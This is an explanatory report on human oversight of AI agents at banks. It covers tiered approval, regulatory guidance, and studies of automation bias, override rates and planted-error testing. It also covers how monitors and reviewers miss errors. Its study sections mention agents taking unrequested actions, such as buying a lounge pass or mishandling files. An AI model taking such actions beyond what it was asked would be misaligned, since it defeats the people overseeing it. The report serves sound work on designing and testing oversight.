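The case for tiered access is that, if five premises are all true, people control every action that matters even though they do not look at most of what the agent does.

| Premise | What would make it false at the bank | How the bank can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits bind the agent | A route to the payment system that skips the policy check | Send dummy refunds above the limit by every known route |
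| Dangerous cases reach a person | A stolen login used for a $95 claim that triggers no rule | Have clerks read a random sample of automatic refunds |
| The reviewer sees what matters | A missing courier record, or a summary that leaves it out | Compare her screen with the full file in a sample of cases |
| The reviewer judges well | A tired clerk who trusts the agent | Mix known errors into her queue |
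| Her decision takes effect | A new account number added after she approves | Change an approved refund and confirm that the software blocks it |

Engineers can test the premises about limits and about the effect of a decision almost completely, because both depend on software. The premises about escalation and evidence are harder to test, because the bank has to search for cases that nobody flagged and records that nobody displayed. The premise about judgement depends on people, whose attention varies from hour to hour.

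Small weaknesses in several premises can add up to a large one. Take the 50 dangerous cases a day from the earlier example. If the fixed triggers and the risk estimate send 90% of them to a clerk, she sees 45. If the screen shows the decisive evidence in 90% of those, she has it for about 40. If she then judges 60% of those correctly and software carries out 98% of her correct decisions properly, the bank stops about 24 of the original 50. Each rate applies only to the cases that passed the previous step, so the calculation does not assume that the failures are unrelated.

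By the same figures, money is better spent on improving the clerk's accuracy than on the software at the last step. Raising the clerk's accuracy from 60% to 80% would stop about eight more dangerous cases a day, while perfect software would stop less than one more.

Of the 26 dangerous refunds that go through, 5 never reach a person, but the dollar limits on automatic refunds cap their cost. A person approved the other 21, and those limits do not apply to them because approval exists to let a refund exceed the limits. A mistaken approval can therefore do more damage than a missed escalation.

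### Sixty correct refunds

Even if all five premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Suppose a small furniture shop's sofas are on a delayed ship. Over five working days, 60 customers dispute payments of $3,000 each because their delivery dates have passed, and the agent proposes a refund for each. Each clerk reviews about 83 proposals a day, including about four of these refunds, finds that the customer is entitled to the money, and approves. The payment software pays exactly what the clerks approved.

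The invented bank recovers each refund from the shop, as card networks generally allow. After losing $180,000 in a week, the shop runs out of cash and closes. Customers with another 200 orders that were not yet due, at $3,000 each, now claim $600,000. The bank also processes the shop's card payments, so it must cover whatever it cannot recover from the bankrupt shop. If someone had noticed the pattern on the second day, the bank could have called the shop, learned about the ship, and offered customers a refund now or a sofa in three weeks.

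No limit failed, every case reached a person, and every clerk saw the evidence and judged it correctly. Yet nobody decided to close the shop. The system did not track a reason that the bank plainly had, and the bank could not trace the outcome to anyone who understood the refunds' combined effect. Each clerk would pass the Board's test for her own cases, but no one could see the total.

It is fair to call this a loss of control because the bank holds all 60 files and makes all 60 payments. It can see the total if it looks, and one manager could change the result. By contrast, nobody is in control when a shop fails because its customers separately decide to buy elsewhere.

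A human disputes desk could make the same mistake. An agent makes it more likely because it prepares similar cases quickly and distributes them among people who have little reason to discuss them. In a slower process, one clerk might have handled most of the shop's disputes and called the owner.

The argument needs a sixth premise, that someone with authority monitors the combined effect of approved actions and can change it. At the bank, software could count disputes by shop, region and type of customer, and alert the team supervisor when a count jumps. A threshold of ten disputes a day for one small shop would have triggered an alert in this case on the first day. But software can count only the totals that someone has defined, so the supervisor also needs time to look for patterns that no rule covers.

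### The Board's Sound Practice 10

Sound Practice 10, the human oversight part of the Financial Stability Board's guidance, asks firms to match oversight to a system's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. The June draft describes six forms, which a firm can combine:

| Form of oversight | What people do | At the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Clerks approve refunds from $100 to $5,000 |
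| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from software that monitors performance | The supervisor investigates a jump in disputes about one shop |
| Human-on-the-loop | Intervene periodically or when necessary | The supervisor watches the total of automatic refunds |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy to allow, set limits and manage the overall effect | The bank sets the $40,000 daily cap |
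| Kill switch | Halt the system or reduce what it may do | The administrator sends every case to clerks |
| Contestability | Hear appeals from people the system affects | A customer asks a person to reconsider a refused refund |

Letting customers contest decisions catches errors that every internal control missed, because a customer knows, for example, whether her sofa arrived. It works only for people who complain. A fraudster who is wrongly given a refund will not appeal, and neither will an honest customer who does not know that she can.

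For agents, the draft recommends a list of prohibited actions and approval at suitable points for others, such as high-risk actions or steps outside the agent's original scope. Firms should also decide what would make them switch from one form of oversight to another. For example, the bank could have clerks handle small refunds again if customer complaints doubled in a week. The draft assigns monitoring after launch to staff who did not help design or develop the system, and recommends that firms record who is responsible at each stage.

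The draft also suggests looking for "rubber-stamping", in which people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. This is hard to detect when the agent is usually right. If 2% of proposed refunds are bad, a clerk who approves every good one and catches 60% of the bad ones will approve 98.8% of proposals, so she has about a 30% chance of approving 100 in a row. A run of 100 approvals is therefore weak evidence that she has stopped reading. A run of 500, or six days' work, would happen only about 0.2% of the time if she were reading as carefully as before.

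The final version of October 2026 went further than the draft, after the Board had received comments and seen more firms take an interest in agents. According to Reuters, the Board called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. Firms can choose their own triggers, so a bank could follow the advice with a threshold of $100 or $10,000.

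The practices remain voluntary, as DIGIT notes. However, the law firm Skadden, in its summary *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), considers them likely to influence supervision because they bring together expectations that major regulators already share.

### The United States and Britain

FINRA's 2026 annual oversight report lists AI agents that act without human validation and approval among the risks for US brokers. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track what agents do, and how to restrict their actions. The report creates no new legal duties, but FINRA's supervision rule is binding and requires each broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA's rules. Ignoring the suggestions would not itself break a rule, but the broker would need another way to show that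 it supervised its agents.

Guidance for US banks is less specific. In April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation revised their guidance on model risk, which is the risk of loss from a faulty or misused model. *Agent Risk Management*, a post on a personal blog, points out that the OCC withdrew its 2011 guidance at the same time and that the new text excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and rapidly evolving. Banks' general duties still apply, and the OCC's framework of November 2026 gives examiners some questions to ask about agents.

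The blog post still finds the basic questions of model-risk management useful: whether an approach is conceptually sound, whether its outcomes support the intended use, and whether someone monitors it over time. A reviewer who asked these questions only about the language model would miss the furniture shop. The questions would need to cover the whole process, including the clerks and the payment system.

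Britain mostly relies on rules that predate AI agents. The law firm Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* reports that the Mills Review found the framework sound, including the consumer duty and the senior managers regime. In October, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice. In LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins reports that firms had welcomed the absence of AI-specific rules but had struggled to work out how the existing ones applied to new situations. Latham & Watkins expects more scrutiny and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the FCA's examples and keep evidence of how they meet the regulator's expectations.

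In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addressed technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Including technology providers matters because a bank's supplier may control the update that causes a loss.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has its own statement on model risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes it as a live supervisory expectation "with enforcement bite". In practice, a bank can depart from the statement but should expect to explain why.

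### The European Union

EU law has the most explicit requirements for human oversight. The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The developer must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The lender that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

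These duties resemble the Board's test, except that the Act does not separately require an incentive to intervene. It also does not require a person to approve every credit score. It requires confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify individuals from biometric data, such as their faces.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for the high-risk duties, but EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone the duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027, in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. The disputes agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category, because it decides about refunds rather than loans. If the bank later used the agent's notes on customers' disputes to decide who gets a loan, it could become part of a high-risk system without any change to its model.

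Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Refusing a loan is a standard example of a decision with a significant effect, but refusing an $84 refund usually would not qualify.

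Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Oversight must be meaningful rather than a token gesture, and the person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and sells them to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and the company gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

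The ruling matters for tiers because the court considered how much influence an output has, whatever the firm calls it. A lending agent in tier 2 only proposes, but if loan officers accept 99% of its refusals after a glance, a court might treat the proposal as the decision. The comparison is not exact, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies. A high acceptance rate could also mean that the agent is accurate. The bank would need evidence that its officers examine cases and can reach a different answer.

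These instruments differ in legal force, so a bank cannot treat them as one list:

| Source | Binding? | What it means for human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board, Sound Practice 10 | No | Match oversight to risk, set approval triggers and check that it works |
| FINRA's 2026 report | No, though its supervision rule is | Consider where agents need a human in the loop |
| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | No | Excludes agents |
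| UK senior managers regime and consumer duty | Yes | Managers take reasonable steps, and the firm acts to deliver good outcomes for retail customers |
| FCA examples of good and poor practice | No | Show how the FCA applies its existing rules |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Competent people can understand, override and stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, now | Limits significant decisions without meaningful human involvement |

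### The dispute over the human in the loop

Regulators agree that people must remain responsible for AI agents, but not on what those people should do. One view is that a person should approve each consequential action. That person can stop a harmful action before it happens, which matters for a payment that the bank cannot recover, and approval identifies someone who examined that particular case. The Board's draft describes this approach as suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, such as for health insurance claims. Article 22 gives this view some legal support for decisions such as whether to grant a loan.

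Critics of human approval mostly object that it cannot keep up with agents. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was unlikely to be realistic (Seers, 2026, for Reuters). She also said that existing frameworks were not built for autonomous agents. Seers describes the speech as a possible shift by the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* reports that Breeden thought more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be necessary.

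Her remark is about "all agent actions", which is more than most supporters of approval ask for. At the invented bank, people approve 300 refunds a day and leave the other 700 to the agent. Her objection is stronger when consequential actions become common. If the 250 medium-sized refunds a day grew to 2,500, reviewing them at 4 minutes each would take 167 hours a day, and the bank would need 28 clerks instead of three.

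A second group would have people command agents by choosing their goals, setting limits, testing the system and watching the results. In the Board's draft, the "human-in-command" form is meant for highly autonomous systems such as agents. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants from banks and insurers took a similar position at meetings in late 2025. They said that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. In February 2026, members of the Bank's AI Consortium, which brings in outside experts, also expected that idea to come under strain, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

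These firms have an interest in cheaper oversight, but they also know how their systems work. Their approach would be more likely to save the furniture shop, because a person watching outcomes can see a total that no clerk sees. It is weaker when a single unusual case matters a lot. A limit reflects what the person who set it knew at the time, and a limit on refund size would not help a customer whom the agent wrongly accuses of fraud.

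Others would let machines do most of the monitoring while people remain accountable. The Financial Stability Board's draft accepts that monitoring may need to be continuous or done by AI, but says firms and individuals must remain ultimately accountable. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets this as an admission that human review cannot grow with the number of agents. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, noted in May 2026 that its members were already experimenting with AI that oversees other AI, and that concern about control and accountability was rising.

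Executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board also questioned individual review that month. According to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026), they considered checking individual outputs inadequate and thought it more important to keep responsibility for the whole process. They were discussing generative AI in general, so their comments do not settle when an agent should need approval for a payment. But their concern applies to the 60 refunds, which went through because each clerk was responsible for an output and nobody was responsible for the process.

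Making a manager responsible for the whole process protects customers only if she also has the power to change it. If she just receives a monthly report that her monitoring software found no problems, she is accountable but controls very little. An AI monitor, like a second agent that checks refunds, may fail on the same cases as the system it watches, a risk that Certavixx Technologies, a vendor, raised in its response to the Board's consultation. The manager therefore needs evidence from outside the monitor, such as a random sample that people review, and the authority to stop the agent based on that evidence.

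The three views suit different actions, so they conflict less than their supporters suggest. Approval works best for rare, serious actions where the reviewer has time and can see the evidence. Limits suit frequent, reversible actions, and automated monitors can watch for totals and patterns that people would miss. The hard cases are actions that are serious, frequent and difficult to undo, such as thousands of loan refusals a day. Reviewing them all properly may cost more than the agent saves, while limits and monitors alone would leave applicants without the human judgement to which Article 22 often entitles them. The bank can then also cap the agent's workload at the number of decisions its staff can properly review.

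## Evidence on people who review AI decisions

A bank that caps its agent's workload at what its staff can properly review needs to know how well those staff review its decisions. Reviewers can show automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. At the invented bank, this would let the disputes agent's bad refunds through. They can also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when the machine is more accurate than the person, which would hold up good refunds.

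Overriding a machine's recommendation helps only when the recommendation is wrong. The most useful studies are therefore those in which researchers later learned the right answer, such as whether a borrower repaid.

### Loan officers who overrule a model

Field studies of lending mostly find that overrides improve results a little on average, although many individual overrides do harm.

The most detailed evidence comes from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its model recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers lent more than the model recommended (161,846 yuan instead of 126,947), charged less interest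 (14.5% instead of 18.2%) and gave borrowers longer to repay (25 months instead of 17). The average loan made a profit of 13,153 yuan, about 9% more than the estimated 12,109 yuan it would have made on the model's terms. But on about 43% of loans, the officer's changes reduced the profit.

Chen and colleagues could not observe what would have happened on the model's terms, so they assumed that each borrower would have been equally likely to default under either set of terms. If smaller loans are easier to repay, this assumption makes the officers look better than they were. The lender also recovers the principal of nearly all its loans, so the study could not test whether officers avoid bad borrowers.

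The paper's evidence on when loan officers help is more useful. They added more value when their notes contained facts the model lacked, such as a family's willingness to support the borrower or an explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the borrower's home town, lagged behind colleagues in the number of loans approved, or worked at the busiest hours. They also did worse when they asked again for data the model had already processed, which the researchers treat as a sign of algorithm aversion. These effects were modest, all under a quarter of a standard deviation.

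A disputes clerk who reads the same file as the agent has less to add than these officers did. She might add more if she had time to phone the shop.

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports an experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information they gave the evaluators and whether they showed them the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone. Lu explained in an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate, so the gain came from correcting a small number of mistakes. Joint decisions turned away fewer qualified borrowers without significantly increasing risky approvals. The results got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often.

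Showing people the algorithm's reasons barely changed how often they disagreed with it, but it helped them disagree in the right cases. The best cue was an inconsistency among the reasons. The benefit of showing reasons seems to conflict with the earlier finding that an AI model's written reasoning made reviewers less accurate when the model was wrong. One likely explanation is that a list of weighted factors can visibly contradict itself, while a language model usually writes a coherent argument even for a wrong answer. A bank should not expect an agent's explanation to help as much as the algorithm's factors did.

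Bankers at a large German savings bank made less difference to accuracy. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 27 of them to judge whether personal loans were good investments. Each judged ten loans, once before and once after seeing an AI system's risk rating, and could earn money for correct answers. The bankers' judgments moved closer to the AI's recommendations but differed from them 30% of the time. Their final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few bankers and only 24 different loans, the study could have missed a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

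Costello, Down and Mehta ran a randomised experiment on trade credit, in which a supplier lets a business customer pay later. Every lender received an automated recommendation, but half had more freedom to depart from it. According to Chen and colleagues, the extra freedom was associated with a greater reduction in credit risk, particularly for private companies without social media accounts. An automated system probably has the least information about these customers.

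### Fraud alerts, money laundering and insurance claims

Two experiments gave fraud analysts a model's risk score and found opposite effects on their accuracy. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), analysts who saw the score took about a quarter less time per transaction but made more mistakes. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), the score saved analysts almost 30 seconds per decision and made them more accurate. The share of genuine payments they stopped fell by 6 percentage points, and they caught no less fraud.

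The choice of cases may explain the difference. The transactions in the 2021 experiment had scores close to the threshold for stopping a payment, where the model's score was least informative. Analysts also found these transactions hard to judge. When they saw the score along with one common type of explanation, they caught only 27% of the frauds and stopped 10% of the genuine payments.

A tiered scheme sends borderline cases to people, so the 2021 result matters more to a bank that escalates cases with uncertain scores. Since the reviewer gets these cases because their scores are uncertain, the bank could hide the scores from her.

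In the 2022 experiment, analysts who saw the score escalated fewer than half as many cases as those who did not, and they were sure of their decisions 24% of the time, compared with 12%. Their greater confidence was at least partly justified, because their accuracy was also higher. If a score raised confidence but not accuracy, senior reviewers would receive fewer of the cases that needed them.

There is much less evidence about money-laundering alerts, partly because a bank seldom learns whether a customer it reported was guilty. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a general form of this problem. Proving that a machine unduly influenced a reviewer requires knowing what the reviewer should have decided without that influence. Where the right answer is unsettled, as it often is for questions of fairness, expert testimony is the only workable proof for now, according to the paper.

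The evidence on insurance claims consists mainly of complaints. TechSpot reports that when claims adjusters mentioned AI in reviews on the employment site Glassdoor, 98% of those reviews were negative. Adjusters often said they had to fix the systems' mistakes. People with a grievance are more likely to post a review, and the figure does not measure how many mistakes adjusters miss.

### Oversight of discriminatory advice

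In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals did not correct an AI system that discriminated. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. About a third decided alone, another third had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans.

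The researchers warned the last group that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, but the group still followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a bias against women with the generic system. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

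Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed who got jobs and loans overall, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over thousands of choices. A manager who saw participants reject the advice in 45% of such cases might mistake this for strong independent judgement.

The task was artificial. Applicants had earned their scores by adding up numbers or by returning money in a game, and the professionals' pay depended on those scores. The generic system predicted the scores better, so the professionals earned more by following it. A real lender also faces laws against discrimination and may have compliance staff who look for it. But the conflict between profit and fairness is realistic. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view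 of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

*Preference for Explainable AI* shows that financial incentives can lead reviewers to avoid explanations of an AI's decisions. Participants acted as loan officers for real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the AI's most profitable recommendation when an explanation revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they still asked for the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations appeared to be purely financial.

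### Results from other fields

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Combining the two tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. If the disputes agent judges files better than the clerks do, their review could make the decisions worse.

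The experiments used older systems, and most tested advice on single decisions rather than supervision of an agent. A later paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), tested professional radiologists and helps explain when human judgment is useful. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's prediction and treated it as independent of their own information. A clerk would make the second mistake if she read a courier's record, saw that the agent had reached the same conclusion from it, and felt twice as sure.

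In a randomised field experiment in college admissions, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) found that arbitrary differences in an algorithm's predictions had little effect on experts' decisions (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). This is reassuring about automation bias, but experts who ignore arbitrary differences may also ignore useful information in the predictions.

An AI tool's influence on the people who review its decisions can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes research by Stevenson (2018) in which judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier practice. A bank that tests its clerks only in the month after launch may measure a temporary effect.

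Better AI can make reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs with AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better system made less effort and were less accurate than those with the weaker one. This supports the concern that clerks will catch a smaller share of errors as the disputes agent improves.

### Whether oversight can make matters worse

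Ben Green reaches a stronger conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which reviews 41 such policies. Green argues that they assume people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. A government can then justify a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that its form of oversight works.

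Yang and colleagues' study at the German savings bank provides some evidence that human involvement reassures people regardless of accuracy. In the second part of the study, they gave real investment advice to 130 customers. Customers followed it more closely when they were told that a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, even though the banker's involvement had not made the advice more accurate. A further experiment suggested that emotional trust was the reason. The customers earned more because following the advice was better than relying on their own judgement, but the same trust would have cost them money if the advice had been bad.

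Green's argument is most convincing where nobody has tested the reviewers, and less so where trained people have extra information and time to use it, as the Chinese loan officers did. The bank can answer the objection by measuring how many errors its clerks catch. If they catch few, it has to change the process and cannot keep citing their approval as a safeguard.

### How people approve agents' requests

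The studies so far looked at people who receive a recommendation. Data on people who approve an agent's actions comes mostly from programmers, whose coding agents ask permission to run commands and change files.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. This may be because nearly all the requests are harmless, or because nobody reads them. To find out, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

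The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this drop may be a selection effect, since the testers who clicked fastest would be the most likely to reach 50 requests.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making its automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also risked little, because they were not working on their own projects. But a quarter of real interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, which suggests that many programmers do not value these requests much.

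The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. A plan describes the agent's intended actions in words a person can judge, and users see plans less often than commands. Users also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the figure does not mean that 39% of plans contain errors.

People seem to supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder reports, from Anthropic's data, that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Over the same range, the share of work steps that users interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The data do not show whether experienced users step in at the right moments.

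For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

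Many survey respondents had informal tiers of their own. In the survey, 98% said they were more willing to allow actions that only read data, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These answers are self-reported, and the results from the planted commands suggest that people are less careful in practice.

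Even a careful reviewer cannot judge some requests, because they don't show what the agent's action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. A bank would create the same problem if it asked a clerk to approve "refund batch 4471" without listing the refunds.

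### Rules set in advance

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, came closest to comparing approval schemes. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised the same simulated agent through 18 actions in a day of emails and travel. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the user. A third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

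| Scheme | Requests per person | Time spent on decisions | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| A model chooses what to ask about | 10 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| Rules set in advance | 11 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules | 40% |

The group with rules had the weakest protection. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions until the agent asked for approval. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, so the rules themselves were seldom at fault. It isn't clear why this group approved more, but people who have just set up a safeguard may feel that it is protecting them. Participants felt equally in control under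 all three schemes, so asking clerks whether they feel in control would not show which scheme works.

This was a short simulation with no real money, and Yan later added participants only to the group with rules, so the assignment was not fully random. The difference between that group and the one with a model was also not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A bank's rules would differ too, because specialists would set them, and few specialists would leave every decision open. The result still shows that a tiered scheme can perform worse than one without tiers if most cases go to a person who approves them.

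### What carries over to a bank

The decline over a long session probably affects clerks too, because it resembles the effect of rare targets in visual search experiments. Any reviewer faces the danger of vague requests and the temptation to replace repeated approvals with a standing one. Salerno and colleagues warn that software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. If a clerk has approved 40 refunds for one shop, the bank should not take this as permission for the agent to pay the forty-first without approval.

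The rates themselves do not carry over to disputes clerks. A programmer approves requests from an agent working on her own task, so every refusal delays her. A disputes clerk is employed to review cases that customers started, and she may lose her job if she is careless. These differences should make her more careful than the testers. But the commands planted in the test were obviously dangerous, while a refund based on a well-forged receipt looks just like a legitimate one.

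Time per decision also varies widely. Participants in Yan's study who approved every action spent about 8 seconds on each. The fraud analysts in the 2021 experiment took about 50 seconds when they had the score and an explanation, and the Chinese loan officers talked to each applicant for half an hour. The invented bank's clerks spend 4 minutes on each medium-sized refund, which is between the analysts' time and the loan officers', so neither the programmers' results nor the loan officers' reliably predict what the clerks will catch.

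### Reading an override rate

Many firms count overrides because the figure is easy to obtain. Like a long run of approvals, a low rate is ambiguous, since it fits both a good agent and an inattentive reviewer. Suppose two disputes desks each review 10,000 proposed refunds:

| | Desk A | Desk B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 90 | 100 |
| Good proposals rejected | 50 | 38 |
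| Override rate | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Share of overrides that are correct | 64% | 72% |
| Wrong refunds approved | 10 | 400 |

Both desks override 1.4% of proposals, but desk B approves 40 times as many bad refunds. Finding this difference requires checking the approved cases, which nobody has done. Reviewing only the overrides makes desk B look better, because a larger share of its rejections are correct.

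Planted errors supply it. If each desk receives 50 of them, desk A should reject about 45 and desk B about 10. The bank can then also estimate how often the agent is wrong:

wrong proposals = wrong proposals rejected ÷ share of planted errors caught

For desk A, this gives 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100, and for desk B, 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500. To count the wrong proposals that were rejected, the bank has a second person recheck the overrides, which is a small job because each desk has only about 140.

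The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, the bank will overestimate its clerks' catch rate and underestimate the number of bad refunds. With only fifty planted errors, the margin of error is also wide. A desk that catches 10 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 11% to 33%, which would put the number of wrong proposals between about 300 and 900. That range is still narrow enough to distinguish the desk from desk A.

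Instead of planting cases, a firm can recheck a random sample of approved refunds. This works well for desk B, where about one approval in 25 is bad. At desk A, a checker would have to reread about 1,000 approved refunds to find a bad one.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often rejected advice, but this did not remove its bias, and the Chinese loan officers' changes lowered the profit on about two loans in five.

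### Tests of remedies

Some experimental evidence supports having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), a study of 199 participants, tested several designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including one that asked for their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone, but people liked them least. The task was to make meals healthier, which is far from banking. The German bankers also judged each loan first, and their final recommendations were no more accurate than the AI's. That study does not show whether the order helped, because no group of bankers saw the AI's rating from the start.

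The evidence that planted errors can measure reviewers' performance is stronger than the evidence that they improve it. The planted command in Claude Code revealed a problem that the approval rate had not shown. The best evidence for planted errors as training comes from the students who searched for a letter on a screen. No published trial has tested whether planted refunds or loan files make a bank's reviewers better at finding real errors.

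Sending reviewers fewer, better-chosen cases saves time, but Yan's results suggest that it may not make them more accurate. In the group whose cases a model had selected, seven of every ten involved unrequested actions, compared with seven of 18 in the group that reviewed every action. People in the first group spent about 12 seconds on each case instead of 8, but they blocked a slightly smaller share, a difference that may be due to chance. Nobody had told them that the model had removed most of the harmless actions. A bank could tell its clerks why each case has reached them, for instance because the refund goes to a new account, and test whether this helps.

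Paying people by volume does clear harm. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) reports a controlled experiment at a bank in which loan officers paid by volume made 31% more loans, and the loans were 15% larger. The default rate rose by 24%, although the approved borrowers looked no riskier on paper.

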